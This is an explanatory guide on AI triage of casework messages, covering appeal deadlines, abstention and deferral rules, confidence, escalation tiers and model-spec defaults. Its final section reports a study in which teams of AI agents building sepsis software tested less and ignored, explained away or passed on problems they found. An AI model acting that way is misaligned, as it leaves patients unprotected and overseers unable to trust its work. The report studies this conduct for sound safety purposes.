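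British time limits may also change. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November, would create a new appeals authority. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) list a clause on "Regulations about time periods".

### Message B, worked through

Message B went to an MP, but American Social Security rules make a useful example because they cover both slow post and public holidays. Suppose that the sender wrote to a member of Congress instead, that the application was for SSI, and that the attached refusal is dated Wednesday 21 October 2026. The message arrives on Monday 7 December. The rule is the Social Security Administration's *Time Limit For Filing Appeal* (2023), and in code it amounts to:

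last day = first full federal workday on or after (notice date + 5 days + 60 days)

The caseworker would see something like this:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refusal of an SSI application | The letter's opening paragraph, quoted |
| Notice date | Wednesday 21 October | The top of the letter, quoted |
| Presumed arrival | Monday 26 October | Notice date plus 5 days |
| Sixtieth day | Friday 25 December | Counting 27 October as day one |
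| Last day to appeal | Monday 28 December | Christmas Day is a federal holiday, and a weekend follows |
| Time left | 21 days | Counting from 7 December |
| Payments to protect | None | The sender wasn't yet receiving SSI |

The caseworker opens the letter, confirms the first two rows and contacts the sender the same day to ask whether they have already appealed. If the office had taken the sender at their word and replied in 15 working days, with only Christmas Day off, the answer would have gone out on 29 December, one day too late.

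Nobody should plan to file on 28 December either. Without the allowance for post, the 60 days end on Sunday 20 December, so Friday 18 December is a safer target. A person also needs to be responsible for keeping the code's calendar current, since an executive order can add a day off for federal staff. The British immigration tribunal's 2014 rules exclude 27 to 31 December from "working days", so code using an ordinary list of bank holidays would wrongly count Tuesday 29 December as one.

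Misidentifying the type of decision would affect the deadline far more than a holiday would. If the same letter had been a Home Office refusal sent to someone in the UK on 21 October, the appeal period would have ended on 4 November, more than a month before the message arrived. For a British benefit refusal, the usual one-month period would have ended on 21 November.

An alert also has to leave enough time to prepare the filing. Sury was concerned that a 10-day limit would give people, especially those in detention, very little time to find a lawyer and raise the $1,030 filing fee. Under the final American rule, they also lose any argument they leave out of the notice of appeal. An alert on the ninth day would be of little use, so the software should schedule alerts by subtracting the preparation time from the deadline.

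### When the date has passed

The software shouldn't close a case or tell the sender it is too late just because a deadline seems to have passed. Social Security staff must always let a claimant file a late appeal, then look into the reason. The agency's *Good Cause for Extending the Time Limit* (2024) applies the same rule to late requests to keep payments going. Some automated notices also go out late, so a claimant who seems to have missed the limit may still be in time.

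A case with a recently missed deadline should stay near the top of the queue, because further delay by the office will make the lateness harder to justify. In Britain, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* asks claimants who apply after a month to explain the delay. The usual outer limit is 13 months, though the department can correct some official errors at any time. For immigration appeals, rule 20 of the tribunal's 2014 rules requires a late appellant to apply for an extension and give the reason in the notice of appeal.

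The Board of Immigration Appeals is much stricter. On 23 November it ruled in *Matter of Gomez Pacheco* that it has no power to relax its deadline, however good the person's reason. *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (Navarro, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had cited the possibility of late appeals only six days earlier. If someone misses the deadline, a lawyer should still decide whether any other route remains.

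### Who is responsible for the deadline

The person who received the decision normally remains responsible for meeting the deadline. Writing to an MP doesn't pause it, because under the immigration rules the tribunal must receive a notice of appeal in time, and an email to an MP doesn't count as one. The MP can't get the tribunal to wait, either. MPs can take up a case with officials and ministers, but the House of Commons Library advises that they must not write to judges or court staff about the timing of a case. Similarly, an inquiry from a member of Congress about a Social Security claim doesn't count as a written request for an appeal.

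Contacting an adviser doesn't extend the deadline either, even if the adviser agrees to lodge the appeal, and many advice charities can't take a case immediately. The sender may not need to wait for one. Right to Remain, a charity that helps people with the British asylum system, explains that someone without a lawyer can lodge an appeal online without legal arguments or evidence.

When an AI handles messages for the department that made a decision, a claimant's message in the Universal Credit journal saying the decision is wrong may itself be a request for reconsideration. The AI should flag it as a possible request, and staff should record the day it arrived, not the day somebody opened it. Otherwise, a request sent on time could be treated as late because of the department's backlog.

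Someone who writes to their MP about an appeal may reasonably believe that the MP's office is handling it, and a friendly promise to "look into it" will strengthen that belief. If the office can't file the appeal, it should tell the sender at once that the deadline still applies, give the date and the place to file, and refer them to a specialist if they need advice. A named caseworker should then track the deadline until the tribunal or agency confirms that it has the appeal, or the sender confirms that they don't want to make one.

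## When the AI is unsure: ask, flag or abstain

An AI can work out how urgent Message B is by counting days, but it can't calculate what the sender of Message A meant by writing that the rent "won't be anyone's problem for much longer". If it has to call that message urgent or routine, it is guessing. It could instead abstain and pass the message to a person. Machine-learning models normally give an answer even when it is likely to be wrong, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*.

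Their survey separates two reasons for abstaining. A case can be ambiguous, like Message A, or unlike anything in the training data, such as a letter about a benefit that started last month. Unfamiliar cases are harder to catch because a model may give a high probability with little basis.

### When a check is worth its cost

The standard rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simplest version, in which every mistake has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of c. The system abstains when the probability of urgency, p, is between c and 1 − c. If a review has a fifth of the loss of a mistake, the system abstains when p is between 20% and 80%.

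In casework a miss costs far more than a false alarm, so the office needs the general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). The system works out the expected cost of each answer it could give, and abstains if even the cheapest one costs more than a review:

smaller of (1 − p) × C_false and p × C_miss > c

Suppose every flag leads to a same-day phone call. As in the earlier threshold example, a needless flag has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 49. A caseworker can also read the message before deciding whether to call, which has a loss of 0.3.

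| Probability of urgency | Treat as routine | Call today | Caseworker checks first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Treat as routine |
| 5% (Message A) | 2.45 | 0.95 | 0.30 | Check first |
| 80% | 39.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Call today |

The system should abstain when the probability is between about 0.6% and 70%. Without a check, the office would ignore everything below 2%, so a check with a low penalty puts more doubtful messages in front of a person. If the penalty for checking were 0.98 or more, a check would never be worth doing.

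### When the reviewer may be wrong too

Chow's rule treats the review as a fixed cost and ignores the reviewer's mistakes. Learning to defer adds them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes are equally bad and reviewing is free, the system should hand over a case whenever

P(reviewer is right) ≥ P(model's best answer is right)

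Both probabilities are for the specific case. A reviewer may be better than the model at tenancy problems and worse at asylum appeals. The reviewer may also have information that the model doesn't have, such as what the sender said on the phone last week.

With the office's costs, a check of Message A costs 0.3 plus the expected cost of the reviewer missing the danger. If a new caseworker misses 30% of veiled remarks about suicide, that is 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.30 × 49, or about 1.04. Calling today without a check costs 0.95, so the office should just call. If a trained colleague misses only 5%, the check costs about 0.42 and is worth doing. (This leaves out the reviewer's own false alarms.)

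A system that uses only the model's confidence can't make this distinction. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) finds that confidence alone is enough if the second judge is equally reliable on every case, but caseworkers aren't. Their reliability also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) adjusts the deferral rule as a reviewer's workload builds up. The NHS 111 clinicians missed more at night, which suggests that this adjustment matters.

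Reviewers also have a queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) account for the delay that each deferred case causes to later ones, so a system may accept an answer during a backlog that it would have deferred to a reviewer during a quiet hour. Once the review queue is full, the system has to accept all its own answers. That may be tolerable for the mathematics and medical exam questions they used, but in casework, doubtful messages would stop reaching people when the office was busiest. A full review queue is a reason to find more reviewers, and doubtful messages should stay flagged until someone has read them.

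Saketos and colleagues deal better with another problem, which is that nobody learns whether an answer was right when the system accepts it without review. A model that looks reliable too early may therefore never be corrected. Their algorithm starts from the assumption that the model is always wrong, however confident it is, and relaxes that assumption only as completed reviews show otherwise. A casework office could start the same way, with people checking nearly everything.

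### Stated confidence

All these rules need a good estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

A chatbot's own rating of "high" confidence is little help, as Weilnhammer and colleagues found with psychiatric emergencies. Numerical confidence is somewhat more useful once it has been calibrated. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across batches of answers. If a model reports 90% confidence in a batch and gets 70% of the answers right, the gap is 20 percentage points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an error of 16 to 27 points for the confidence that four models stated, but only 3 to 11 points for confidence that researchers had calibrated separately.

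An office could calibrate a model's scores on its own labelled messages, but a well-calibrated model can still miss every urgent message. If 1% of messages are urgent, a model that classifies every message as routine with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### When two models agree

An office might run two models, accept their answer when they agree and send the other cases to staff. Zhou and Li tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*. They labeled 300 messages from an online medical service as self-care (144), needing a routine appointment (93), needing a clinician within 24 to 48 hours (37) or emergency (26). Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed the labels, and the researchers changed 38% of them but did not have clinicians confirm the results.

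They then tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek with zero, four and twelve worked examples in the prompt. Twelve examples helped on average, but Qwen did best with four. They also combined the stronger models into five pairs.

| Label both models chose | How often it was right, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
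| Clinician within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 45–56% |

Agreement between models was fairly reliable for self-care but usually wrong for urgent review. Most of the urgent review errors were probably false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and Llama agreed on urgent review 66 times and were wrong 49 times. GPT-4o-mini had labeled only 10 emergencies as urgent review, so at least 39 of the 49 messages were less urgent than the label. No two models agreed that an emergency was self-care, but this is weak reassurance because there were only 26 emergencies.

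The self-care figure is also less impressive in a casework queue, where calling every message routine would be right about as often.

The pairs of models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages. In an office that gets 2,000 emails a month, staff would have to settle 640 to 850 of them. Even if reviewers settled every disagreement correctly, they would still miss the mistakes that both models made. Zhou and Li conclude that when both models choose self-care, their answer might be accepted automatically, with audits, but that people should review anything urgent. These models are small or old, and newer ones would probably do better.

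Newer models may not make more independent mistakes, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Applied to urgent messages, where the models miss shares m1 and m2 and their misses have correlation ρ, it is:

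both miss = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

If each model misses 20% and the misses are independent, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss 8.8%, more than twice as many.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

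Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In a casework queue, the only model to rate a message urgent may therefore be right. The office should have someone look at the message, as far as staff can handle the false alarms, even if the other models disagree.

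### Asking the same model again

Running one model many times and counting how often it gives the same answer is cheaper, but agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a science question agreed, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions weren't about triage. Still, a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer, so an AI has reason to involve a person when its answers vary, but shouldn't skip the check just because they agree.

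Asking a model to review its own work has a similar problem. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared ten models and found that those whose reviews agreed more with their earlier output also reproduced more doctor-confirmed mistakes.

A better test is to ask the model about both a statement and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an office can detect this without knowing which is true. For each message, the office could separately ask whether "this sender may be in danger today" and "nothing suggests that this sender is in danger today" are true. If the model accepted both, the message would go to a person. The test can't catch a model that consistently accepts only the false statement.

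### Unreadable text and missing facts

Ordinary software can detect some causes of doubt without relying on the model's judgment, such as an attachment that won't open, a scan that produced almost no words, a message cut off mid-sentence, or an answer from the model that fits none of the categories. All of these cases should go to a person. An unreadable letter that produces a blank result should never count as showing no sign of risk.

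Missing facts are harder to handle, because models tend to answer without them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at abstaining and that training models to reason made them worse at it, though carefully written instructions helped. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified part of the cause in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Leading models often mentioned in their reasoning that a necessary fact was missing but answered anyway, and they abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. Even after training on these questions, one Qwen model detected the missing fact in 77.8% of them but abstained in only 63.6%.

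Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The trained models abstained almost every time they detected a gap. An office can use the same order of steps without training a model. The model first lists any missing fact that could make the message more urgent, and ordinary software sends the message on if the list isn't empty. Nearly every message is missing something, so the list has to include only facts that would change what staff do.

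Models may also fail to notice that information is missing. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that models treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. In their example, a woman reports a headache but doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The model recommends routine follow-up without asking how quickly the pain peaked. They cite Auger and Scott's test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the history was cut to 20% of the full version, the share of cases in which models recognised that they couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

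When the models in the Macquarie replication could answer in free text, they often made their advice depend on a missing fact, which is another reason to give them a field for missing facts.

### Asking the sender

Getting a missing fact can be more useful than getting a second opinion. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the machine and the human expert each have half the information. Either one is right half the time when deciding alone, but the machine does better if it gets the missing fact from the expert and then decides. In casework, the sender often has the missing fact.

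The AI can ask whether the sender of Message B has already appealed, or which benefit has stopped, but the office should check its own records first. The office should also write the questions in advance, because letting a model choose its own can make it less accurate. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%. By contrast, in Breda and colleagues' randomised study of 13,917 people, systems that followed a structured interview did better than those that let the user lead. For a stopped payment, two questions might be enough: "When did the money last arrive?" and "Do you have food, heating and any medicine you need?"

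Other doubts should go to a caseworker. To find out whether the sender of Message A is suicidal, a caseworker should phone rather than rely on an automatic email, because a caseworker on the phone can hear hesitation, follow up an evasive answer and stay on the line. A caseworker should also handle messages that contradict the file and messages in which a relative and the claimant give different accounts.

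An automatic question is also the wrong response in three situations, even when the sender knows the answer:

- The sender may be in danger now. Someone who writes that they have taken an overdose needs the emergency procedure, and a question only adds delay.
- The sender may not reply. Allan Hamilton's GP practice answered his email with a question, and he was found dead two days later. A message should keep its urgency while a question is outstanding, and a person should take over at a set time if no answer comes.
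- Someone else may see the question. If the office asks the sender of Message C in her online account why she is moving, or whether she is safe at home, her abusive partner may read it. A person should use a contact method that she has already said is safe.

The AI should also be careful when a sender replies with reassurance. Senders play things down, and Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that models tuned to be warmer are more likely to go along with a user's mistaken belief. A date or a payment record can lower a message's urgency automatically, but a reply such as "I'm fine, honestly" shouldn't.

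### What a flag should say

Zhou and Li's labelling guide is a useful starting point. Annotators recorded a label, whether information was missing, what it was, and which other label might apply. The models tested had to report only whether information was missing, so the study doesn't show how well models would identify the missing information or suggest another label.

A caseworker needs four things from a flag: the words that raised concern, what is unknown, what would change the judgment, and by when someone must look. For Message A, arriving at 10.40am, it could read:

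| Possible reference to suicide | |
|---|---|
| Words that raised concern | "It won't be anyone's problem for much longer." (last line) |
| Practical problem | Housing payment down by £42 this month, and the landlord wants the difference |
| Not known | Whether the sender means moving out or suicide. Whether the file has an earlier risk marker, because the system can't open it. |
| What would change this | More urgent: any mention of a plan, or an earlier risk marker. Less urgent: the sender tells a member of staff that they are moving out, and the caseworker has no other concern after speaking to them. |
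| Act by | Read the whole message by 11.40am. Phone the sender today. |

If the AI showed only a score, such as "Urgency: 5%", a busy caseworker could easily take it to mean that the message is 95% safe, even though 5% is above the office's threshold. The caseworker would also have to search the message for the reason for the score. A generic disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so please check", is no better, because it appears on every message and gives no information about this one.

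The flag quotes the sender instead of giving the model's explanation, since Sivanathan and colleagues warn that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable. Software can check that the quoted words appear in the message. If they don't, the system should keep the flag, remove the quotation and note that it couldn't find the words, because the concern may still be right.

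## Handing a case to a person

A caseworker can see what the concern is from a flag like the one for Message A, but somebody still has to act on it. In several of DWP's reviews, staff had noticed the danger but nobody took the next step. Escalation makes one person responsible for that step, and an office has to decide how escalation will work before it switches the AI on.

### The procedure

1. Trigger. A rule in the office's table applies, or the model quotes words that worry it. Staff can also escalate by hand.
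2. Receiving role. The alert goes to one named person on duty, never to a shared mailbox. Bystander experiments in the 1960s found that people are less likely to help when others are present, and five caseworkers copied into one email can each assume that a colleague has it.
3. Time limit. There are two, one for accepting the case and one for acting on it.
4. Handover. The caseworker gets the whole message with its attachments, the flag, the sender's phone number and address, any safe contact method, earlier messages and markers (including closed ones), and a copy of whatever the system has already sent.
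5. Receipt. Opening the alert doesn't count. The caseworker has to accept the case, and it stays theirs until they record what happened or a colleague accepts it from them.
6. No response. The alert moves to the next person on a list, and the last name on the list is someone with the authority to pull staff off other work.

For Message A, the rent query with a possible reference to suicide, which arrives at 10.40am, the steps might run like this:

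| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10.41 | The duty caseworker gets an alert, and the sender gets a holding reply |
| 10.55 | Nobody has accepted, so the alert goes to the deputy |
| 11.10 | Still nobody, so the system phones the office manager |
| 11.40 | Whoever accepted the case has read the whole message |
| By 3pm | They have phoned the sender at least twice |
| 3pm | If the sender hasn't answered, the safeguarding lead decides what to do next |

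An unanswered call shouldn't close the case. In a letter to the Work and Pensions Committee, Timms (2025) reported that DWP had tried to phone 82,400 claimants who might need extra help moving to Universal Credit. That figure counts the claimants DWP tried to phone, so an office that measures its escalations the same way won't know how many people it reached.

The safeguarding lead might ask the police to check on the sender of Message A, but the police may decline. Forces in England and Wales now generally attend such calls only if there is a crime or a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. The lead therefore needs the sender's exact words, the time of the message and an address. Many people give only an email address, so an office's web form should also ask for a phone number and a postal address.

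### Four tiers

The tiers below are a proposal. No official body has set these times, and an office would have to test them on its own cases.

| Tier | Examples | Who receives it | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger to life now | An overdose, a plan to die today, an attack under way | Safeguarding lead on call, day and night | Accept within 5 minutes. Phone the person or the emergency services within 15. |
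| 2. Abuse or a safeguarding concern | Violence or control at home, a child at risk, a veiled remark about suicide | Duty caseworker with safeguarding training | Read within an hour. Contact the person the same day by a safe method. |
| 3. Loss of home, income or legal status within days | Bailiffs due, a stopped payment, an appeal period still running | A caseworker who knows that area of law | Read within two working hours. Contact the person the same day. |
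| 4. Known vulnerability in a routine case | A change of address with an earlier note about abuse, a benefit cut for someone with a past risk marker | The caseworker who has the file | Hold automatic letters and decisions at once. Read within three working days. |

A case that belongs to two tiers gets the faster response time and keeps any precautions from tier 4. An unread refusal letter goes in tier 3 until someone has worked out the deadline.

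Tier 4 could easily cover most of a benefit office's queue. Timms explained that DWP considers people vulnerable if they have complex needs and require extra support to use its services safely, and that it deliberately keeps no fixed list of vulnerabilities. That is sensible for a jobcentre adviser talking to a claimant, but software needs a more definite rule. It could hold for a person only the steps that might hurt someone, such as a payment cut, a sanction or a letter that shows an address, and let everything else go through.

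Large departments have staff for these roles. In March 2024, ministers told the Work and Pensions Committee that DWP had more than 30 senior leaders for complex cases and 480 visiting officers, who could refer someone directly to a council's safeguarding team. An MP's office may have four staff, and one of them would fill most of the roles. The office should at least agree in advance who that person can phone for advice.

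### Nights and weekends

An office open 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, so if messages arrived evenly, about three-quarters would come in when nobody was there.

Few MPs' offices could staff a night rota alone, but several could share one. Rethink's survey suggested that an office might hear from someone in acute distress one to four times a month. For 100 offices, that would be about 3 to 10 contacts a day outside working hours. If only about 15% of flags were correct, as with DWP's journal tool, the rota would get roughly 17 to 66 flags a day. One or two people could check that many, although the phone calls that followed would take longer. Rota staff would need access to each office's messages, which constituents should know about.

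An office with no rota should state above the message box that nobody reads messages at night, and give emergency numbers there. If it also scans the messages so that staff can open the most worrying one first on Monday, its software could identify a suicidal person on Saturday without alerting anybody, which would be very hard to explain to that person's family.

Having the AI call the police itself is a poor way to fill the gap. With 15% precision, more than five in six calls would be mistaken, and officers would go to the homes of people who had written about their rent.

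### What the sender hears meanwhile

A holding reply for an MP's office that receives a message on Saturday 5 December might read:

> This is an automatic reply. Nobody has read your message yet. If anyone is in danger now, call 999. To talk to someone, call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. The office is closed until 9am on Monday 7 December. A caseworker will read your message by 5pm on Tuesday 8 December. If things get worse before then, phone the office when it opens. Don't wait for us if you need urgent help. If you have a letter with a deadline, writing to us does not extend it.

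The emergency numbers come near the top because someone in crisis may not read to the end. Everybody gets the same text, so nobody can tell from the numbers what the sender wrote. The email software should also leave out the usual copy of the original message.

The reading time given in the holding reply has to be one that the office actually meets. If staff usually take three weeks, the reply should give three weeks, so that the person can go to an advice charity instead. People can't plan around "We aim to respond as soon as possible." For a message in tier 1 or 2, the alert to staff goes out at the same time as the holding reply, which doesn't count as a response.

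### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

An office can restrict what its website chatbot discusses, but Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for what their models should do when a life is at risk, whatever the deploying organisation's instructions.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) lists several defaults for Anthropic's models that hold regardless of those instructions. Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when there is a risk to human life, even if it can't go into more detail. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. An office may legitimately tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, but Claude would still have to give a suicidal constituent the emergency information.

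These protections are for "users", and someone whose email is waiting in a queue may not be one. When an office's software passes the email to Claude for sorting, the office is the customer giving instructions and the email is a document. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about the wellbeing of such people, but the default about emergency services doesn't clearly cover them. They also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match what they wrote, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

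OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts its rules on imminent harm and self-harm at the "root" level, which developers and users can't override. Models should try to prevent imminent harm and always advise people in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The self-harm rule also covers indirect remarks when the context strongly suggests a credible risk. In one example, a person who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible danger without saying where to buy one. Message A is similar but gives less evidence of risk. In separate guidance on teenagers from December 2025, OpenAI wants its models to urge them to contact emergency or crisis services if the risk is imminent.

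The 2025 document also limits what a model should do by itself. When a user reports someone lingering outside their home at night, the model should tell them to call the emergency services, and it is "overstepping" if it replies that it is contacting the police.

OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The older rules are therefore probably still a fair guide, but an office should check the current wording before relying on them.

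Neither company's rules help much when the model can output only a category. If the software accepts just "housing" or "benefits", the model has nowhere to put a warning, and any advice to call 999 goes to a database instead of the sender. The office has to give the model a field for flagging danger and connect it to the on-call phone. If the model refuses to process a distressing message, that message should also go to a person.

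### Acting without permission

When someone's life is in immediate danger, a caseworker can contact the emergency services without the person's consent. British data protection law allows an organisation to share personal information to save a life. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lets it share information to protect children and adults at risk when it can't reasonably get consent, or when asking would undermine the protection. The caseworker should share only what the emergency services need, such as the address, the person's words and any known medical condition, and record why they didn't ask for consent.

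Abuse that isn't an emergency is harder to handle. An adult who understands the risk can usually refuse a referral to social services, and may have good reasons, such as fear of what the abuser will do after a visit. Staff should normally ask for permission before making a referral, if they can ask safely. They have a stronger case for going ahead without permission if a child or another adult is in danger, or if the person can't make the decision or is being coerced.

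The US Privacy Act also has an emergency exception, which lets a federal agency disclose a person's records in compelling circumstances affecting someone's health or safety. The agency must then send a notice to that person's last known address. If the sender of Message C were dealing with such an agency, that address might be her abusive partner's home, so a caseworker would need to update it safely before the agency sent the notice.

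The AI shouldn't decide whether to make a referral. A referral can break up a family or provoke an attack, and the AI has usually seen only one message. It can put the facts together and show the caseworker the office's policy. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told its models to seek authorisation or hold back when they are unsure whether they may share sensitive information.

### How a reply to Message C could cause harm

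A confirmation that shows her new address could put the sender of Message C in danger, and so could several well-meant replies. A partner who can read her account would learn from "We're sorry to hear about your situation" that she has talked to somebody. The partner could also see a text message on her locked screen or overhear a voicemail. If the system adds a domestic abuse helpline number only to the replies it sends to people it has flagged, anyone who knows this and sees the number can tell that she has been flagged.

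A safe contact record needs more than a phone number. It might read "Text only, weekdays before 3pm, no voicemail, don't write to the old address." When staff do call, they should first ask whether it's a good time to talk, because the person can answer yes or no even if someone is listening. If anyone else picks up, staff shouldn't mention the case.

Some people use a codeword to signal abuse. DWP takes part in the Ask for ANI scheme, a minister told the Work and Pensions Committee. A person asks for "Ani" ("action needed immediately"), and trained staff take them somewhere private. An AI that read "Is Ani in today?" could easily mistake Ani for a colleague and file the message under staff enquiries. The rule table should list such codewords under tier 2, and the sender must get the same automatic reply as everyone else.

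### How staff miss a case that reaches them

Too many alerts wear down the people who receive them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians in the United States became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated. These reminders were about routine care, so caseworkers might well take a suicide alert more seriously, but most flags from DWP's journal tool are false alarms. Only tier 1 cases should interrupt someone with a phone call or an alarm. An alert that staff have dealt with should come back only if something has changed, and the screen should show what changed.

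Staff can also read too much into the absence of a flag. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested this with specialists reading mammograms, some of whom used software that marked possible cancers. On cancers the software left unmarked, readers who used it were right 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed, and the technology is old. But a caseworker skimming 100 unflagged emails has the same temptation to assume they are safe.

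Those rates give a rough idea of the effect in casework. Suppose software catches 80% of urgent messages, and staff without software would catch 46% of the ones it misses. Together they should find about 89%. If staff are less alert when a message has no flag and catch only 21% of the rest, the total falls to about 84%. The software still helps, but the office misses nearly 50% more urgent messages than it expected. The screen should label unflagged messages "not yet read by a person", never "no risk found", because the first label is accurate and less reassuring.

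Closed markers cause a similar problem because staff may take "closed" to mean that the danger has passed. This may have happened with Tamara Logan's file. DWP seems to have published no count of how often staff overlook these markers, so the evidence consists of individual cases. Timms recognised in his letter that people's vulnerabilities change over time, which is a reason both to close a marker when things improve and to look at it again before cutting someone's benefit.

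OpenAI says ChatGPT now uses "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Casework notes should be as short and factual, but deleting them after a set time, which protects privacy, could also remove a warning shortly before the person needs it. An office could hide old notes from everyday view and have the system show them again when staff are about to stop a payment, impose a sanction or start an eviction.

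### A bank's agent for customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that NatWest, a British bank, built to talk to customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions over several turns, classifies the case and sends it to the right team. A second agent watches for customers who seem vulnerable or want to stop, ends their automated chat and directs them to another route, such as a phone line to a specialist team.

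The bank had no labelled chats to test it on, so Atreya and colleagues built "digital twins", AI customers based on real phone transcripts and case records. In about 3,000 of these cases, the best version classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%. The researchers don't give the accuracy of either system, so readers can't tell how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

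Precision and recall for the hand-offs were both above 90%, much better than DWP's journal tool, but the tests used a set of trigger phrases, and people often don't use the expected phrase. Precision would probably also fall in a real queue. If half of the test conversations needed a hand-off, 90% precision and 90% recall would mean that the agent wrongly handed over 10% of the conversations that didn't need one. In a queue where only 2% of people needed a hand-off, its precision would be about 16%.

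Atreya and colleagues measured whether the agent recognised that it should hand over the case, but a customer who gets a phone number may still never reach a specialist. A casework office would do better to have the specialist call the person, or to keep the chat open until a member of staff joins.

GPT-4.1 and the experts both graded the conversations, and they agreed only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer might feel frustrated. The ratings were yes-or-no, so random guessing could produce 50% agreement. An office therefore shouldn't rely on a model to judge whether its hand-offs treat people kindly. The bank's agent blocks messages that aren't in English. An immigration office that did this would shut out many of the people it most needs to hear from, so it should pass those messages to someone who can get them translated.

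### Several agents and nobody in charge

The bank already uses more than one agent, and a casework office might have one to read attachments, one to judge urgency and one to write the holding reply. Even if each did its job correctly, together they could still miss a dangerous message. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents are less careful than a single agent running on the same model.

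In one experiment, agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders.

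With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. That is about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models. A more capable model didn't reliably make the team safer or less safe, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in a second experiment, on recommending news articles.

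The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, so they found fewer problems, and they more often ignored the ones they found, explained them away or left them to another agent. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The same differences accounted for much less of the gap in the news experiment.

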